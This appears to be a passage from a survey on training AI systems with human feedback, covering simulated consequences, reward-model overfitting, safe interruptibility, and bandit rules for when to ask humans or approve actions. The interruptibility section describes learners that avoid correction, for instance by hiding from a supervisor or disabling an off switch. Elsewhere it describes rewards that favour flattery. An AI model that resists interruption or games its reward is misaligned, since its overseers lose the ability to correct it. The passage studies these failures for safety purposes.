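If the real outcome takes too long to arrive, a developer can simulate it. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators the simulated consequences of an AI system's advice before collecting their feedback. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, training on this feedback led to more useful advice than training on immediate reactions, while satisfaction remained high. According to the paper, a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. An evaluator who sees a wrong prediction of the outcome may reward bad advice.

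Using several measures makes a loophole easier to notice. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods, instead of a single positive or negative reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour is raising the reward and penalise it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot, trained with reward models that predict which replies people prefer. On conversations from users, one reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Measuring engagement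 wouldn't detect flattery that kept people talking, because engagement is also a user reaction.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

A robot can avoid correction by staying away from places where people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The robot should go outside, where the reward is higher. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot earns more by staying inside.

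If each job is a single choice, going outside now earns 0.5 on average, less than 0.6. The robot may learn to stay inside, although the designer still considers carrying boxes more important.

Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards different targets:

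$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{actual}})$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and γ discounts future rewards. Q-learning assumes the robot will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes.

When the robot is outside, its best action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. The person sometimes forces it to shut down instead, which counts as a different action worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so going outside still looks better than sorting. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes, including shutdowns, and gets 0.5, so the robot stays inside.

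Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa doesn't. With a small change, Sarsa has it too. After an interruption, the modified version uses the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed. The proofs assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The learner also has to keep exploring, so an interruption can't always take effect at first, although the probability that it does can rise towards 1.

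Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruptions because of whether their estimates include the imposed actions. Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy". That distinction doesn't explain the difference, because *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an on-policy version of Sarsa can also ignore interruptions. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward include the imposed actions, so they have an incentive to avoid intervention, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such policy-search methods could easily be made safe.

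Safe interruptibility doesn't help if the correction itself lowers the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has specified the right reward and that interruptions are separate from the task. RLIF instead includes a penalty for each takeover in the reward, so Q-learning would learn to avoid takeovers. Similarly, a learner that receives −0.25 for a rejected code suggestion would learn to avoid rejections.

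A learner that ignores interruptions also can't learn from them. The warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain, and someone will have to carry it back half the time. If the shutdowns prevent damage to the robot, the designer might want it to learn to stay inside on wet days.

A developer can sometimes train a system on the content of a correction without penalising it for being corrected. HG-DAgger trains the car to copy the driver's recovery, and a keyboard could likewise train on the word the user typed without a penalty for the rejected suggestion. This removes the direct incentive to avoid corrections, but errors that users don't notice remain a problem.

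## Deciding when and how to ask

Users can't correct errors they don't notice, so a designer who wants to find those errors has to get the information in another way.

| Method | What it reveals | What it costs | How the answer may be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the suggestion | What the user does unaided | The help the suggestion would have given | The user may settle for something easier to produce |
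| Ask after an acceptance | Whether the user wanted something else | An interruption | The user may simply confirm what they accepted |
| Require approval before acting | Whether the user objects to a proposed action | A delay before every action | The user may approve without checking |
| Send random cases to a second reviewer | Errors that the user missed | The reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy | The reviewer may not know what the user wanted |

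Omitting the suggestion is the only way to ensure it doesn't influence the user's answer. On a keyboard, this takes the user little extra effort, but with a coding agent, the user would have to do the whole task.

When a system asks a question after the user accepts a word, "Is this right?" encourages a yes. Asking the user to pick the best of several words, without marking the one they accepted, gives less of a hint.

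Requiring approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, but an approval provides little information if people approve almost everything, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did.

A reviewer can also miss errors, but having two reviewers check the same suggestions independently makes it possible to estimate how many. Suppose they check 1,000 accepted suggestions. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 60% of the first reviewer's errors. If that reviewer also found 60% of all errors, those 30 errors suggest a total of about 50. Together the reviewers found 46, so they missed about four. The number missed is higher if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

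### Paying for each observation

All four methods have a downside, so the designer also has to decide how often to use them. Tucker and colleagues study a learner that picks an action in every round and then decides whether to pay a known amount, c, to see the reward. One of their examples is moderating short-lived messages, where a system has to decide immediately and only a human assessor can judge whether it was right. They connect this to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when people can check only a small part of what they do.

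Their simplest rule, Fixed-N, runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, pays for the first n observations and then stops paying. Suppose the algorithm's regret over n observed rounds is at most A√n, where A is a constant. Its average regret per round is then at most A/√n, and Tucker and colleagues assume that it does no worse after the observations stop. Over T rounds, the total is at most

$$cn + \frac{AT}{\sqrt n}$$

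This is smallest when $n = (AT/2c)^{2/3}$, which gives total regret of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and matches their lower bound.

With A = 1 and a million rounds, the learner should buy 10,000 observations if each costs 0.5, and total regret, including the cost of observations, is 15,000. If the cost rises eightfold to 4, the learner should buy only 2,500, and the total doubles to 30,000. Asking less often limits how much a more expensive reviewer increases regret.

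Fixed-N requests the same number of observations however easy the problem is. Another of their rules, Worth-it-Width, stops once it has identified the best action or found that the difference is too small to matter. By the same reasoning as for feedback graphs with hidden losses, paying for observations to tell two actions apart is worthwhile only if their average rewards differ by more than roughly $(c/T)^{1/3}$. With c = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.046, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

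If every round is alike, a learner that stops paying never has a reason to start again, because it learns nothing new. If contexts differ, an unfamiliar case may come up later. For this situation, Tucker and colleagues propose a rule called Delta Max Regret, which pays for an observation if

$$\text{rounds left} \times \text{reduction in the largest possible loss per round} \;>\; c$$

An observation that reduces the largest possible loss by 0.0001 per round reduces it by a total of 10 when 100,000 rounds remain, but by only 0.1 when 1,000 remain. In the linear model, the learner can calculate this reduction before requesting the observation, because the learner's uncertainty depends on which cases it has observed and not on the rewards.

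Tucker and colleagues tested the rule on records from Yahoo's front page, where the company had placed articles at random. Over 1,000 rounds, with penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per observation, the rule did about as well as a linear model trained on all the available data without penalty. Fixed-N did poorly because it requested more observations than it needed. But Delta Max Regret is a heuristic, and Tucker and colleagues don't prove a regret bound for its contextual version.

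### Handing uncertain cases to an expert

In Tucker and colleagues' model, an observation comes after the learner has acted. In *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), the learner can instead hand the decision to a human expert. It keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the data so far. It finds the action with the highest reward predicted by any of these functions, then finds the lowest reward any of them predicts for that action. If the two predictions differ by at least Δ, the expert chooses the action. Otherwise the learner acts alone.

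Suppose Δ is 0.3. The learner asks if the predictions for its chosen action range from 0.5 to 0.9, and acts if they range from 0.6 to 0.8. In the second case, the chosen action is at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because it is worth at least 0.6 and no action is worth more than 0.8. In general, an action the learner takes without asking is at most Δ worse than the best, provided that the true reward function is in the set.

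Su and colleagues prove that the number of questions is at most of order $d^2\log T/\Delta^2$, where d is the number of features in a linear model of rewards. Halving Δ may therefore quadruple the number of questions, but running the system for longer adds few. The learner has to see what the expert chose, but not how well that choice turned out. If it couldn't see the choice, it could remain unsure about the same cases and keep asking forever.

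The experts in this model make mistakes. They choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r}$, where r is the action's expected reward and α measures their skill. With α = 1 and three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0, an expert picks the best one only 51% of the time. If each question loses c on average, because of the expert's mistakes and any fee, the best choice of Δ gives regret of order

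$$(c\,d^2\,T^2)^{1/3}$$

This depends on c and T in the same way as Tucker and colleagues' result. To guarantee that asking does no worse than a standard bandit algorithm that never asks, c must be at most of order d/√T. For ten features and a million rounds, that is about 0.01 per question, so the guarantee requires very good experts and a very small c.

Su and colleagues ran a simulation with three actions and 300 rounds, in which the experts had α = 1 and Δ was 0.75. A learner that saw only the experts' choices stopped asking after about 100 rounds, while learners with richer feedback stopped within 30. The learners that relied on these unskilled experts' choices earned less in total than the algorithm that never asked. But when they acted alone, they avoided the very low rewards that algorithm received early on.

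Asking worked better on three real datasets, which covered a robot picking up food, heart disease and medical images. A linear model predicted rewards badly on these datasets, so the algorithm that never asked also did badly. But in the two medical tests, the simulated expert always gave the correct label, and those labels counted towards the learner's total reward. The medical tests therefore show the value of a perfect expert more than that of the rule for when to ask.

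### Asking when the policy is undecided

Some models don't keep a set of plausible reward functions, but almost any model that chooses at random can report its probabilities. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, use the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log \pi(a\mid x)$$

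A policy that gives two words a 50% chance each has an entropy of 0.69, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.056. The learner asks for help if the entropy is above a threshold λ, which the developer finds by trying several values.

Entropy is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how much the learner could still find out. For the typist who ends messages equally often with "thanks" and "cheers", the policy may rightly stay at 50% each, so a learner following the rule would never stop asking. In MixUCB, the predictions get closer together as data accumulate, so the learner eventually stops asking.

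Seraj and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets in which each item has several correct labels. A simulated expert either chose the label or penalised the learner for choosing one the expert didn't recommend. Learners that asked in fewer than 30% of training steps had lower regret than two existing methods. But Seraj and colleagues picked the best threshold and expert accuracy for this comparison, which favours their method.

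More accurate experts did not always help. The table shows the average total regret of one algorithm, PPO, on the Delicious dataset (lower is better).

| Expert's accuracy | Expert chooses the label | Expert penalises the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 111 | 101 |
| 40% | 134 | 119 |
| 60% | 175 | 127 |
| 80% | 137 | 140 |

Seraj and colleagues suggest that inaccurate advice makes the learner try more labels because it is more random. In several other combinations of algorithm and dataset, the expert's accuracy made almost no difference. In both cases, the learners made poor use of good answers, so choosing the right moment to ask was not enough.

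### Errors that the learner is sure about

A system that asks users only when it is uncertain never asks about the cases in which it is confident and wrong. Suppose a keyboard makes 10,000 suggestions and the company can ask users about 500 of them. The keyboard has low confidence in 500 suggestions, half of which are wrong. It has high confidence in the other 9,500, of which 4%, or 380, are wrong.

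| Where the company asks | Unsure errors found | Confident errors found |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 unsure cases | 250 | 0 |
| 500 cases at random | about 12 | about 19 |
| 400 unsure and 100 confident cases at random | about 200 | about 4 |

Asking only about unsure cases finds the most errors, but it doesn't reveal that most errors are among the confident cases. A fully random sample gives a fair estimate of the total, but most of its questions are about good suggestions. The mixed plan keeps most of the benefit of each. It has a 98% chance of finding at least one error among the confident cases, and it estimates their error rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The company can still estimate the overall error rate without bias, because it knows the probability of asking in each group and can use it to weight the answers.

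Random checks are much less useful for finding rare errors. If one confident suggestion in 10,000 were wrong, asking about 100 of them at random would have a 1% chance of finding an error.

A model that can't represent the truth is likely to make confident errors. On the medical images in Su and colleagues' tests, the best linear model of rewards earned only about a tenth as much as the best linear classifier. The learner's set of reward functions therefore did not include the true one, so the guarantee about acting alone did not apply. Training that treats silence as approval can also make a system confident about mistakes that users overlook. A system that asks only when its remaining policies disagree can make confident errors too, because the policies may all agree on a wrong suggestion.

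### Mistakes that can't be undone

Regret adds up losses over many rounds, which makes sense if a bad round has no lasting effect. It is a poor measure when one mistake can do irreversible damage, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records. A system with a 0.01% chance of such a mistake in each round has a 63% chance of making at least one in 10,000 rounds.

MixUCB limits only the expected loss from each action the learner takes alone, so the learner may still take actions that sometimes cause disasters. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a risky one has a 60% chance of earning 1 and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0. The risky action earns 0.4 less on average, so a threshold of 0.5 allows it. To prevent this, the designer would have to use a smaller threshold or give disasters a lower reward.

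Learning by trial also fails here, since the learner can't try the disastrous action to find out how bad it is. Requesting an observation afterwards, as in Tucker and colleagues' model, comes too late. For actions that can't be undone, the safest rule is for the learner to ask beforehand, however confident it is. Such actions should also be a small share of all requests, so that the person approving them has a reason to read each one.

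### How much exploration users tolerate

When a system explores with its own users, it can give them worse recommendations. Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, measured how much exploration people notice. They asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. The service recommended five films at a time, based on the films each person had shortlisted (Microsoft, *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*). Depending on the group, zero to five of these recommendations were random.

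Including one or two random films made no significant difference to how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. When there were more, ratings fell significantly and people clicked on and shortlisted far fewer of the recommended films, so heavy exploration reduced the data it was meant to collect.

The study found no significant difference, but with six groups of about 100 people, it could have missed a small effect, which may matter to a service with millions of users. Each person also used the service only once, so the study can't show whether people would lose patience over months. On the other hand, the random films were a harsh test, and a system that explored with popular films would probably annoy people less.

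The result depends on users being able to ignore a bad film and look at the other four. A keyboard that shows three words could similarly use one position for exploration. If it shows only one word, a random word replaces the only useful suggestion it could have made in that round.

### Making feedback easier to give

A designer may be able to get more feedback without exploring more. In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) had people choose a film with two versions of an interface and analysed 444 valid responses. In some comparisons, people could read about a film by hovering over it in one version but had to click a button in the other.

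The researchers counted a click on the button, or at least two seconds with the mouse over a film, as a sign of interest. When the interface showed only posters, sessions averaged 3.34 signs with the button and 4.93 without it, or 48% more. When it also showed each film's title, year, rating and genre, the averages were 3.59 and 4.89, or 36% more without the button. People later rated how much they wanted to see some of the films. For a given kind of sign, these ratings were about the same in both versions, so the extra signs seemed to be as good as the rest. People also preferred the version without the button and found it less demanding.

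Part of the increase may be automatic, because people who hold the mouse over a film to read its description will often stay there for two seconds. The study also measured interest rather than corrections. But the same idea should apply to corrections, since Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of takeovers includes the effort of stepping in. In that model, if a person's own action would be better by 1, reducing the effort from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of a takeover from 50% to 69%. A one-tap way to report a wrong word might therefore lead people to report more of the errors they notice, though it wouldn't help with errors they don't see.

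### Exploring without making users worse off

Users may tolerate exploration because they don't notice it, so their tolerance doesn't show that it is fair to them. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that must respect each user's interests while it learns. A fiduciary is someone with a duty to act for another person's benefit. Taken literally, this duty would require the system to recommend to each user whatever currently looks best for them, so it would rarely learn anything new.

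Bahar and colleagues propose a weaker standard. They compare each recommendation with the user's default, the option the user would pick without the system. The system may choose among options at random, as long as the expected reward of this lottery, given everything the system knows, is at least that of the default.

In their example, three options have fixed but unknown rewards. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, option 2 from 0 to 20 and option 3 from 0 to 10. The averages are 15, 10 and 5, so option 1 is the default. The system has to recommend it to the first user, and then knows its value. That value determines what the system may do next.

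- If option 1 is worth 5 or less, the system may try both of the others.
- If it is worth more than 10, the system may never try anything else, because both alternatives have lower averages.
- If it is worth 8, the system may recommend option 2, whose average is 10. It may also recommend option 3 as part of a lottery, as long as option 2 has a probability of at least 60%, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

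In the last case, up to 40% of such lotteries send the user to option 3, which the system expects to be worse than the default. The main guarantee therefore applies to the lottery, not to each recommendation, and a user who gets option 3 might reasonably feel let down. Bahar and colleagues also define a stricter standard that would rule out option 3 here, because the system could never recommend an option it expects to be worse than the default.

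Discovering a good option gives the system more freedom to try others. If option 2 turns out to be worth 14, the system can mix it with option 3, as long as option 2 has a probability of at least one third. If option 2 is worth 8 or less, the system can never try option 3.

Protecting users in this way can leave a better option undiscovered. There is a 65% chance that option 1 is worth more than 10, in which case exploration ends after one user. If option 1 is worth 11, there is a 43% chance that option 2 is better, but no later user will find out.

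A blank suggestion bar meets even the stricter standard, since users type what they would have typed without suggestions. But it would still violate a fiduciary duty taken literally, because it withholds a suggestion that is expected to help.

### Whether mandatory approval helps a learner

In some fields, people have to approve a system's decisions anyway. Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, argues that this requirement is "a statistical asset rather than a deployment constraint". In the paper, software proposes nightly prices for rental properties, and a manager can accept or replace them. Miroshnichenko extends the claim to regulated decisions, such as those about drug doses and loans.

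A new pricing algorithm would take years to learn from one property's bookings, so a developer may want to start it on old data. Normally, the developer would have to correct for an older system having chosen the prices in that data. Miroshnichenko claims that no correction is necessary if the same manager approved prices under both systems, because the prices that guests saw would then have the same distribution.

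This is not always true. Suppose the old system always proposes the standard price, the new one proposes 20% more, and the manager accepts 90% of proposals and otherwise charges 10% more.

| Price charged | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 0% |
| 10% more | 10% | 10% |
| 20% more | 0% | 90% |

The two distributions match only in the 10% of cases where the manager overrules the software. They would be identical if the manager overruled it every time, but then the algorithm would have no influence. If the manager approved everything, the old data would contain only the old system's choices, as if there were no approval step. The tendency to approve without checking therefore removes the supposed advantage.

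According to the paper's own appendix, the equality "need not hold in general". The appendix then argues for a weaker claim, that old data are a valid starting point for the new algorithm if both systems choose from the same prices and the manager's behaviour is stable. Old data can be useful in this way, but that doesn't depend on approval.

The evidence is also weak. A statistical test of whether the old and new prices had the same distribution gave a p-value of 0.000, which Miroshnichenko interprets as a strong match, but a p-value that low is evidence that the distributions differ. In a simulation of 200 nights, starting with old data reduced regret by 6.4% compared with starting without it. The real data came from one property with two rooms, and Miroshnichenko acknowledges that the demand model used for evaluation was fitted to the same data that trained the algorithm.

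Even a careful manager can make the data misleading. If the manager raises prices for a local festival that isn't in the records, the rooms will sell anyway, and the algorithm may underestimate how much high prices deter guests.

Approval does produce useful data when the manager replaces a bad price, because the replacement is a correction. How useful the data is depends on the share of bad prices the manager notices, which the company can estimate by planting some. Suppose it inserts 40 obviously bad proposals at random, with a safeguard that prevents them from taking effect, and the manager rejects 12, or 30%. If the manager also rejects 60 genuine proposals, all of them bad, and notices genuine errors at the same rate, there were about 200 bad genuine proposals. Real errors are probably harder to spot than planted ones, so the true number is probably higher.
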